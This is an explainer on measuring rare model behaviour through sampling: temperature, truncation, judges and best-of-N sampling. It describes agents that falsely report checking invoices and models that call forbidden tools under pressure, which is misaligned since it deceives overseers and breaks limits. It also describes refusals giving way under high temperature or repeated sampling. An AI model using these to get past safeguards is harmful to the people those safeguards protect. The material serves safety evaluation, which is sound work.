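# Temperature changes, best-of-N sampling and the search for rare behavior in tests of what AI models tend to do

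## What does it mean to test a model's tendencies by sampling?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A tester therefore can't learn much about how the model tends to behave from one reply. Testers usually collect many replies and count how many show the behavior they are studying, such as flattery, a false report of finished work, or help with something dangerous.

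Counting works well for common behavior but badly for rare behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares the hundreds or thousands of prompts in a typical test with the billions that models in public use process every day, where a prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smaller service that receives a million prompts a day. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a harmful output, the service produces one harmful output a day on average. A test of a thousand prompts would miss the behavior 999 times out of 1,000.

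Testers have several ways to look for behavior this rare. They can change the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less likely. They can also draw far more samples, keep only the sample that shows the behavior most strongly, or sample from an altered model and correct for the alteration. None of these methods settles whether an output that appears once in a million draws shows anything about what the model values, or how much so small a probability should count in an estimate of the harm the model may do.

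### Tokens and rollouts

A language model generates text one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small research models studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

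A rollout is one complete answer from the model. When the model works as an agent, with tools for opening files or sending messages, the rollout is the full sequence of its actions and the results the tools return.

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer o made of the tokens o₁ to o_T:

P(o | x) = p(o₁ | x) × p(o₂ | x, o₁) × … × p(o_T | x, o₁, …, o_T₋₁)

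Each factor depends on the prompt and on every token before it. (In an agent's rollout the later factors also depend on what the tools returned, but only the model's own tokens contribute factors.)

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion, even though nothing in it is surprising. Almost every long text is improbable, so the improbability of an exact text means very little. The combined probability of all the texts that show the behavior is what matters for a test. One token can also account for nearly all of a behavior's rarity. If a model almost never opens its answer in a certain way, but continues predictably once it has, the behavior is about as rare as that opening.

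Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness. The software then always takes the highest-scoring token, so each prompt has exactly one answer.

### Propensity and capability

A model's propensity is how likely it is to behave in a given way in given circumstances, as opposed to whether it can. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly as "the likelihood of a model to pursue harmful actions if empowered", and summarizes the difference between ability and propensity as "can-do" against "would-do". Other researchers apply the word to harmless traits too. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 propensities, including extraversion and the need for achievement.

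One success can be almost enough to show that a model has a capability, such as producing a correct proof, even if the model fails in the other 999 of a thousand attempts. A test of propensity instead measures how often the model behaves in a certain way, so one instance in a thousand means that the model mostly does something else in those circumstances.

A low frequency can come from a lack of skill, since a model that never sabotages a program may not know how. Sehwag and colleagues try to remove this ambiguity by giving the model two tools and telling it that both achieve the same result. One is safe. The instructions forbid the other and describe the damage it would do. Since calling either tool is easy, the choice should reflect tendency more than skill. The safe tool then returns an error every time, while a series of up to twelve messages puts the model under growing pressure to finish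 the job. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model calls the forbidden tool at any point.

Under the highest pressure, the models in the study averaged a score of 46.9 percent. OpenAI's o3, one of the most restrained, scored about 2.2 percent with no pressure. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the experimenters gave the forbidden tool an innocent name and left the warnings about it unchanged, so no single number describes o4-mini's propensity to misuse tools. Although the two tools are nominally equivalent, only the forbidden one ever completes the task. The score therefore measures what a model does when the permitted tool keeps failing, over as many as 156 turns, which is a harder test than a free choice between two working tools.

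Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe a further difference between capability and propensity in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More capability helps with a task or at least does no harm, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1 percent chance, and both do worse than a system in between, even if they can do the arithmetic. They also object to the common practice of reporting a propensity as a single rate, because that rate depends on the mix of situations in the test and can reflect skill as well as tendency.

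Asking a model what it would do is easier than watching what it does, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against treating questionnaire answers as measurements of how a model behaves across real deployments. Even sampling an answer a million times would only give a very precise estimate of how the model answers questionnaires.

### Elicitation probability

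Jones and colleagues give the central quantity its name. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that one rollout from that prompt shows the target behavior. Let B(o) equal 1 if the rollout o shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Then

p(x) = Σ P(o | x) × B(o)

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. In words: add up the probabilities of every rollout that shows the behavior. Nobody can carry out this sum directly, because the number of possible texts is astronomical, so testers estimate it by drawing rollouts and taking the fraction that are hits.

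Suppose a company uses a model as a bookkeeping assistant. The prompt lists twelve invoices, provides a tool for opening them, and asks the model to check them all. The target behavior is a false report, in which the model says it checked every invoice but the log shows it left some unopened. A tester runs the prompt 1,000 times at the same settings and finds 3 false reports. The estimated elicitation probability is 3/1,000, or 0.003.

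That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three hits. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0087, roughly a fourteenfold range. If the true value is 0.003, a tester who had stopped at 100 rollouts would have had a 74 percent chance of seeing no false reports (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). At that rate, a company that ran the same prompt 100,000 times should still expect about 300 false reports.

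The elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces the behavior being tested, carries more information than any single answer. One rollout shows only whether the behavior occurred, while the probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Two prompts that have produced only clean answers may differ in this probability by a factor of a thousand. Simple counting can't detect such differences when the behavior is very rare. If the probability is far below one divided by the number of rollouts, the count is almost always zero, and as Wu and Hilton note, a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

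The figure of 0.003 applies only to this model, prompt and settings. A tester who changed the temperature or reworded the request would be estimating a different number.

### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A company's overall rate of false reports is the average elicitation probability across all the prompts its staff send. That average can be low for two very different reasons.

Suppose a model gives a false report in one of every million requests on average. One prompt in a million might contain an odd combination of file names that makes the model give a false report every time, while all other prompts are safe. Or every request might carry the same one-in-a-million chance. In either case, the company's records would show about one false report per million requests. Rerunning the prompt that led to a false report would help distinguish the two cases, because the model would give another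 false report in the first case and almost certainly would not in the second.

Angell and colleagues describe two axes of safety evaluation, the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. They observe that most earlier work tried many prompts but drew only one or a few outputs from each. In their experiments, they sample the same prompt up to 10,000 times, and for some prompts a harmful output appears only after that many draws or more.

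Wu and Hilton studied rarity over prompts alone. They ran their models at temperature zero, so only the input was random, and they assembled each input from randomly drawn tokens. The behavior they tested for was simple: the model gives its highest score to one particular token. They ran more than four billion random inputs to establish the true rates, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Chatbot users don't type random tokens, but this artificial setting allows an exact definition of both the inputs and the behavior.

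Whether the prompts or the outputs are rare determines where testers should put their effort. If the prompts are rare, testers need to find the right one, since even a million rollouts of a safe prompt will never reveal the odd file names. One rollout of the right prompt is then enough. If the outputs are rare, choosing prompts more cleverly doesn't help in the pure case, and testers need more rollouts or a better way of estimating. The distinction also matters for safety, because rare prompts can become common when the users or their habits change, or when somebody goes looking for them, which is Wu and Hilton's reason for studying them. Rare outputs will appear without any such change if people ask often enough.

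Real models lie between the two extremes. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a prompt can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Tests of longer conversations show a similar pattern. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that generates test scenarios for a behavior the researcher specifies. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently brought out the behavior, some consistently failed to, and those with middling average scores gave unstable results. This is partly because scores near either end of the scale have little room to vary. Some of the variation also comes from the tool, which uses a second model to play the user and so does not repeat a conversation word for word.

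A single percentage over many scenarios doesn't show how the rate varies between them. PropensityBench's average of 46.9 percent would be the same if nearly half the scenarios triggered the forbidden tool on every run and the rest never did, or if each scenario triggered it on nearly half of its runs.

### The judge

Much of the practical difficulty lies in determining B(o) in the formula, because someone has to decide which rollouts are hits. A thousand rollouts are tedious for a person to read and a million are impossible, so testers usually give the job to a classifier called the judge, which is most often another language model.

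Before a judge can count anything, the tester has to define the behavior. In the bookkeeping example, the tester must decide whether a model that opened an invoice but read only its first page has checked it, and whether "the invoices look fine" is a claim to have checked them all. The tester may find 3 false reports under a strict definition and 11 under a loose one. Both counts can be correct because they measure different behaviors, each with its own elicitation probability. A tester who chooses the definition after seeing the rollouts may unintentionally favor the one that gives the more striking count.

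Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the definition of undesirable behavior from the judge that applies it. They posit an ideal criterion that specifies exactly which answers are undesirable, and treat the judge as an imperfect stand-in for it. Their example of a bad criterion is "the answer contains the word 'hibiscus'". A judge could apply that rule without a single mistake, and the resulting rate would still have nothing to do with safety. A careful definition also doesn't help much if the judge misapplies it, and the problem gets worse as the behavior gets rarer and false alarms begin to outnumber real hits.

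Many judges give a grade, and the tester must then choose a cut-off. Angell and colleagues use a judge that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. Gupta and colleagues have a judge score each rollout from 1 to 10 and count those that score 7 or more. In some experiments, Jones and colleagues save effort by checking only for a telltale keyword, or by computing the probability of one exact sentence, which misses every other way of saying the same thing. The choice of judge can change the result a lot. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled a model 100 times on each of 50 requests, and one judge counted every request as a failure while another counted half.

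Testers can check a judge's scores against people's. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 rollouts by hand and compared the results with the scores of eleven judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores (1 would be perfect agreement on the ordering). It agreed with people most reliably at the top and bottom of the scale, which is encouraging for behavior that is blatant when it occurs. But the 40 rollouts covered twelve behaviors, with only three or four rollouts each, and the team had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to Opus 4.1's mistakes. The team also had judges score the same rollouts five times. The Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. A tester who ran a judge as variable as GPT-5 twice on the same thousand bookkeeping rollouts might get 3 false reports the first time and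 5 the second.

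## What does changing the temperature do to rare outputs?

The temperature acts at the point where the model's scores turn into probabilities. Researchers call the scores logits and the conversion formula the softmax. If token i has the logit z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing token i is

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 this gives the model's unmodified distribution. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits and so flattens the distribution, while a lower one stretches them and sharpens it.

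Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum:

p_i(T) / p_j(T) = exp((z_i − z_j) / T) = (p_i / p_j)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. This never changes how the tokens rank by probability, but it can enormously change the gaps between them.

Suppose the bookkeeping model has left an invoice unopened and is about to report on its work. Only two tokens can come next, one with probability 0.999 that leads to an honest report and one with probability 0.001 that begins a false one. The odds against the false report are 999 to 1. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so the odds fall to the square root of 999, about 32 to 1, and the rare token's probability rises to about 0.03. The last column of the table covers a behavior that needs two such tokens in a row.

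| Temperature | Probability of the rare token | Two such tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00005 | 1 in 370 million |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1 in 1,100 |

At T = 1.5, a tester would need about 10,000 rollouts, on average, to see a behavior that takes a million at T = 1. By the same arithmetic, the behavior would almost never appear if the tester lowered the temperature to 0.7.

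Raising the temperature doesn't make every rare behavior more likely. A behavior that requires twenty particular choices in a row, each between two equally likely tokens, has a probability of 0.5²⁰, also about one in a million. The two tokens stay equally likely at every temperature, so the behavior's probability doesn't change however high the tester goes. Raising the temperature mainly helps with behavior that depends on a few very unlikely tokens.

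### Why high temperatures produce nonsense

The two-token example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the usual token has a probability of 99.8 percent, the rare one has 0.1 percent, and the last 0.1 percent is spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens that make no sense in context. A senseless token then comes up in 0.1 percent of draws at T = 1, 27 percent at T = 1.5 and 87 percent at T = 2. The rare token reaches only 0.4 percent at T = 2, because most of the probability has moved to the senseless tokens. If every position had these probabilities, a twenty-token sentence sampled at T = 1.5 would have about one chance in 500 of containing no senseless tokens.

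Real distributions aren't this flat at the bottom, but the effect is well known and is called neural text degeneration. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, describe it as the main historical limit on sampling at high temperatures. The damage also builds up, because the model continues from the text it already has. One senseless token puts it in a context it would almost never reach at T = 1, which is one reason to ask whether a high-temperature test still examines the same model.

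Garbled text is hard to judge. In the bookkeeping test, a model at a high temperature might mistype an invoice number in its report, and a judge that compares the report with the log could count the typo as a false report. A judge that searches for refusal phrases may count gibberish as compliance because it finds no refusal, while one that looks for useful help counts it as safe behavior. These errors change the measured rate for reasons unrelated to the behavior being tested. Testers can limit the problem by putting incoherent answers in a separate category.

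### Greedy decoding and truncation

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token each time, a method called greedy decoding. It suits testers who want repeatable results, but it hides almost everything about rare behavior. A model that refuses a request with probability 0.51 can give the same greedy refusal as one that refuses with probability 0.999. Angell and colleagues found harmful answers to many more prompts by sampling at temperature 1 than by taking one greedy answer.

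Truncation can remove rare outputs at any temperature. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p truncation keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to p. The software sets the probabilities of the tokens it removes to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. In an example from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so the software chooses between A and B, and C cannot appear.

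In the bookkeeping example, a top-p of 0.95 removes the token that begins the false report, because the honest token alone has a probability of 0.999. If every false report begins with the removed token, the elicitation probability is now exactly zero, and no number of rollouts would produce one. Raising the temperature may not help. In the order that Firebase describes, the filters are applied before the temperature, so no temperature can restore the token. Software that applies the temperature first would keep the token, but only at temperatures above about 2.3.

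Truncation removes behavior that depends on one very improbable token, but not behavior that is improbable only as a whole. A top-p filter of 0.95 leaves the twenty even tosses untouched, because no single step in them is unlikely.

Many open models come with truncation switched on. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports tests of open models at their suggested settings, which for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct are a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8, and for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct are a temperature of 1.1 and a top-p of 0.95. A test at the suggested settings measures what users get if they don't change them, which is often what a tester wants. But if such a test finds no cases of a behavior, truncation may be the reason, and the behavior could appear when someone runs the model without it.

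### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

Language model software applies temperature to one token at a time, not to complete answers. Tempering complete answers would mean raising each one's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, which is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible text. Raising the temperature this way would flatten the distribution over answers and give every rare answer a predictable boost. Tempering one token at a time can have a very different result.

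For example, a model might refuse a request with probability 0.999, always in the same words, and start to comply with probability 0.001. If a compliant answer can then go in any of 1,000 equally likely directions, each complete compliant answer has a probability of one in a million. At T = 2, applying the temperature to each token raises the probability of the compliant opening to about 0.03. Later tokens only affect which compliant answer appears, so about 3 percent of answers comply. Applying the temperature to whole answers would instead take the square root of each answer's probability. The refusal would keep a weight of about 1, and the 1,000 compliant answers would get 0.001 each, which also adds up to 1, so half of all answers would comply.

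The example is close to real refusals, which are very uniform. Howard and colleagues looked at 91 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, refused under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals opened with the same few words.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer. If an opening with a probability of 0.6 leads to 100 equally likely answers and an opening with a probability of 0.4 leads to just one, greedy decoding takes the more probable opening and returns an answer with a probability of 0.006, never the one with a probability of 0.4.

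No general factor converts a behavior's rate at one temperature to its rate at another. A behavior that appears in 1 percent of rollouts at T = 2 might have a probability of one in 10,000 at T = 1 if it depends on a single unlikely token, or close to 1 percent if it is rare because it requires many choices between roughly equally likely tokens. A count at high temperature can show that a behavior is possible, but to find its rate at the ordinary temperature, a tester needs either the token probabilities or a new count at that temperature.

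### How refusals and safety verdicts vary

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings alone could weaken the safeguards of open models. More recent work has measured the size of the effect.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts. A model should refuse about half of these prompts and answer the rest. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. Then they sampled ten answers to every prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, with truncation to keep the text readable. Three judge models labeled the answers by majority vote, and incoherent answers did not count as refusals.

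At T = 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9 percent of the time on prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. Rates for individual models and prompt sets ranged from 84 to 98 percent. The largest model in the study, Qwen3.8-27B, had the lowest rate, so larger models were not obviously more resistant. The loss seems bigger when measured by prompt instead of by answer. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38 percent of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

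Those two results also suggest that a minority of prompts account for most of the failures. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1 percent chance of losing its refusal on each try, about 57 percent of them would lose it at least once in ten tries. The observed shares are much lower, partly because the 8.1 percent includes incoherent answers. The uneven spread of failures across prompts probably explains the rest of the gap.

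Some of the prompts were harmless and the model should have answered them, so a lost refusal is not necessarily a harmful answer. The comparison with greedy decoding also combines the effect of sampling at all with the effect of raising the temperature from 1 to 2. On prompts the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7 to 1.4 percent of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

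The team also found that, on prompts Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43 percent of the samples at T = 2 differed from the greedy answer within the first four tokens. About half of these matched no known refusal opening, and the others were refusals in different words. A judge that searched only for stock openings would have marked roughly a fifth of the samples as failures, about three times the share that the panel marked.

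To preserve refusals, Howard and colleagues propose starting each answer greedily, returning it if it is a refusal, and otherwise starting again at the high temperature. This raised the average from 91.9 to 98.3 percent and added 2 to 4 percent to the typical waiting time for other requests. A service with this check would fail far less often than the model alone would in a test at the same temperature.

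In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) studied lower temperatures and varied the random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature and no truncation. A judge sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial answers and compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one verdict across the 20 runs. The share of requests whose verdict changed between seeds at the same temperature rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

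The figure for T = 0 looks odd partly because greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same request, although in theory it should give the same one every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4 percent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6 percent. The likely cause is that graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding differences are enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The judge, whose temperature Larsen had left at the default of 1, also contributed. It gave mixed verdicts on 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers.

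Much of the instability comes from borderline cases. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the share of requests whose verdicts changed fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Verdicts on requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while those on the 15 requests about self-harm hardly varied.

Larsen also measured how often the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict across the five seeds. Agreement fell from 98.7 percent at T = 0 to 90.3 percent at T = 1, and Larsen recommends drawing more samples as the temperature rises. This is sensible advice for finding a model's usual response, but the majority verdict is the wrong measure for rare behavior because a request that draws one harmful answer in five counts as safe.

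In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0 percent, so higher temperature did not simply make the models less safe. Larsen suspects that less coherent answers failed to engage with the request, but the study did not categorize incoherent answers separately, so a real drop in compliance remains possible. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7, averaged over five random seeds, and found no discernible effect on how often models built on Mistral gave harmful answers. This is compatible with Larsen's unstable verdicts, because models can become more likely to comply with some requests and less likely to comply with others while the average stays the same.

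These experiments took only five or ten samples per prompt at each temperature, too few to show how temperature affects truly rare outputs. The case for using temperature to find one-in-a-million behavior therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic, which depends on how an output's low probability is spread across its tokens.

### Which models still let users set the temperature?

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it at any temperature, but the companies behind several leading closed models have removed that option. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and top-p settings from their requests unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A tester who turns reasoning off is testing a model that may behave differently from the version most people use.

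Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and says that some values return an error. The restriction also covers Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, still accepted either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping the temperature at 1, because lower values could make the model loop or reason worse. Google (2026) then deprecated all three settings in July 2026, and in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* it asks developers to delete them from their requests.

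Some services accept the temperature setting but ignore it, without an error message to alert the tester. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page warns that the model ignores custom values, and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says the same of Claude Sonnet 5. A tester who missed these notes could run a thousand rollouts at a nominal 0 and a thousand at a nominal 1.5, find the same rate of false reports, and conclude that temperature has no effect on the behavior. A good check is to compare the variety of answers at the two extremes, which should differ greatly if the setting works. Checking only whether answers vary at T = 0 isn't reliable, because Larsen's greedy answers varied so much.

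With a fixed temperature, outside testers have the advantage of measuring rates at the setting the public uses, but they lose a way to find rare outputs with fewer rollouts. For the behavior in the table that needs two rare tokens, they need a million rollouts on average, where 10,000 might have been enough if they could change the temperature. They often can't calculate the rate from token probabilities instead, since OpenAI also withholds those when reasoning is on. And if a developer truncates the distribution without announcing it, an outsider who sees no false reports in a million rollouts can't tell whether the model rarely produces them or truncation has made them impossible.

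## What do repeated sampling and best-of-N selection bring to light?

Repeated sampling means drawing many rollouts from one prompt at unchanged settings, so testers can use it even when they can't change the temperature. It is slow, but every real hit is an answer the model gives under those settings.

### The chance of at least one hit

If one rollout shows the behavior with probability p, it fails to show it with probability 1 − p. For independent rollouts these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all N rollouts miss is (1 − p)^N. In every other case there is at least one hit:

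P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−pN), so the chance of at least one hit depends only on pN, the expected number of hits. If a behavior has a probability of one in a million, a million rollouts give an expected count of one, but the chance of at least one hit is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. The average is still one because about a quarter of such tests produce two or more hits, which offsets the 37 percent that have none. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit requires about three million rollouts, since e^(−3) is close to 0.05, and a 99 percent chance requires 4.6 million.

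The formula holds only if each rollout is an independent draw under the same conditions. With a fixed random seed, the software may return the same answer a million times. In tests of agents, a less obvious problem is that one rollout can change the conditions for the next. If the bookkeeping assistant marks an invoice as opened and nobody resets the records, the next rollout starts from a different situation and has a different elicitation probability.

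### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

Angell and colleagues show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, in plain wording, with no attempt to trick them. For each request, each model gave one greedy answer and then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

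| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one of 313 requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to about 56 of them.

Each percentage is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so a request that draws one in 10,000 samples counts the same as a request that draws 5,000. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be at 74 percent and still refuse almost every time. By the formula above, a request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of being counted in the right-hand column, and a request with a probability of one in 100,000 has a chance of about 10 percent. The column therefore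 shows roughly the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds one in 10,000.

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order is reversed. This can happen if Qwen has higher probabilities of answering harmfully on a smaller set of requests, while Llama has small probabilities on many more. Which model would produce more harmful answers in total depends on the average elicitation probability, which neither ranking shows.

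The judge comparison by Nguyen and colleagues also shows such a jump, with far fewer samples. When their model, the older Llama 2 7B, answered each of the 50 requests once, the failure count was zero under all three judges. After 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the lowest of the three counts was half of the requests. One of the researchers informally read the answers and put the figure at about 42 percent, so judge error alone does not explain the increase.

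Neither experiment gives a rate for the leading models of 2026. Angell and colleagues studied small models that don't reason before they answer, and they tested single requests instead of conversations. They also ran the models without the filters that companies often add to public services. A tester who wants to know how a frontier model's refusals hold up over 10,000 tries has to measure that model, because the numbers in the table may not carry over. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B looked almost equally safe on greedy answers, at 1.0 and 1.6 percent, but after 10,000 samples Qwen had given a harmful answer to more than twice as many requests as Phi-4.

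### Why more samples keep finding new prompts

In the table, more sampling revealed more prompts that can produce harmful answers. This can happen without a rise in the overall rate of harmful answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, with 5 answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge flagged 7.50 percent of answers in the short run and 7.54 percent in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one flagged answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

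As in Howard and colleagues' tests, a minority of prompts produce failures often, and many others do so rarely or never. If every prompt had the same risk of failure, 150 answers per prompt would have exposed failures on practically all of them, but the observed share was 27 percent. Part of the increase may be false alarms, since a human reader who checked 200 answers agreed with only about four in five of the judge's flags.

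Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a small statistical model to predict which prompts with no failures so far would fail in the longer run. The model ranked these prompts using their wording and the results of the five-answer run. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25 percent of the prompts that failed in the longer run, compared with the 10 percent expected from random choice. A tester who can draw only a limited number of extra rollouts could use such a ranking to decide which prompts to sample again, though three quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the top tenth.

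The unevenness also explains a pattern that puzzled researchers. For a single prompt, the chance of having seen no hit shrinks exponentially with the number of rollouts, because each rollout multiplies it by 1 − p. Across a set of prompts, the share still without a hit often shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, where each tenfold increase in rollouts divides the share by the same number. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

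Suppose half of the prompts in a set have an elicitation probability of one in ten, a quarter have one in a hundred, an eighth have one in a thousand, and so on. Ten rollouts per prompt expose most of the first group and little else. A hundred expose the whole first group and most of the second. Each tenfold increase exposes roughly one more group, and each group is half the size of the one before, so the share of prompts without a hit halves each time. Each prompt follows its own exponential curve, but rarer prompts always remain. About 16 percent of prompts would have no hit after 1,000 rollouts each, and 2 percent would have none after a million.

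In general, the share of prompts without a hit after N rollouts is the average of (1 − p)^N over the prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), this average falls in proportion to N^(−b) when N is large. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the total implies this build-up of prompts near zero. In the example above, b is about 0.3. (Their own measure is the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly equal to the share of prompts without a hit once most prompts have had one.)

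Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and the curve for each one was exponential, as the formula predicts. The harmful-prompt data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), which had found that the safeguards of leading models fail on more prompts as attempts increase, roughly following a power law. In those data, the success rate of one model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues traced this to the absence of prompts that very rarely succeed. Every prompt had succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so there were no such prompts to slow the rise in the overall success rate.

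A power law with a small exponent gives testers no natural point at which to stop searching. If 1,000 further rollouts expose only a few new prompts, that doesn't show the remaining prompts are safe, because a tail of prompts that rarely trigger the behavior produces the same slow rise.

### Predicting a large sample from a small one

If the curve has a regular shape, a tester may be able to draw 100 rollouts per prompt and calculate the result for 1,000. Using each prompt's observed hit rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N fails for the prompts that matter most, those with no hits in 100 rollouts. Their estimated probability is zero, so the formula predicts no hits in any number of rollouts.

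Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that estimates the spread of probabilities over the whole set of prompts. It treats them as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The smaller α is, the more prompts lie close to zero. SABER finds the α and β that make the observed hit counts most likely. For large N, the predicted share of prompts with at least one hit is then

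1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. This is a power law with α as its exponent, in agreement with Schaeffer and colleagues.

The version that Feng and colleagues found most accurate in most cases starts from the share already observed after n rollouts and extends only the remainder:

share without a hit after N = (share without a hit after n) × (n / N)^α

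Suppose 60 percent of prompts have had a hit after 100 rollouts each, and α is 0.3. Going to 1,000 rollouts per prompt multiplies the remaining 40 percent by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. That leaves about 20 percent without a hit, so the predicted share with at least one is about 80 percent.

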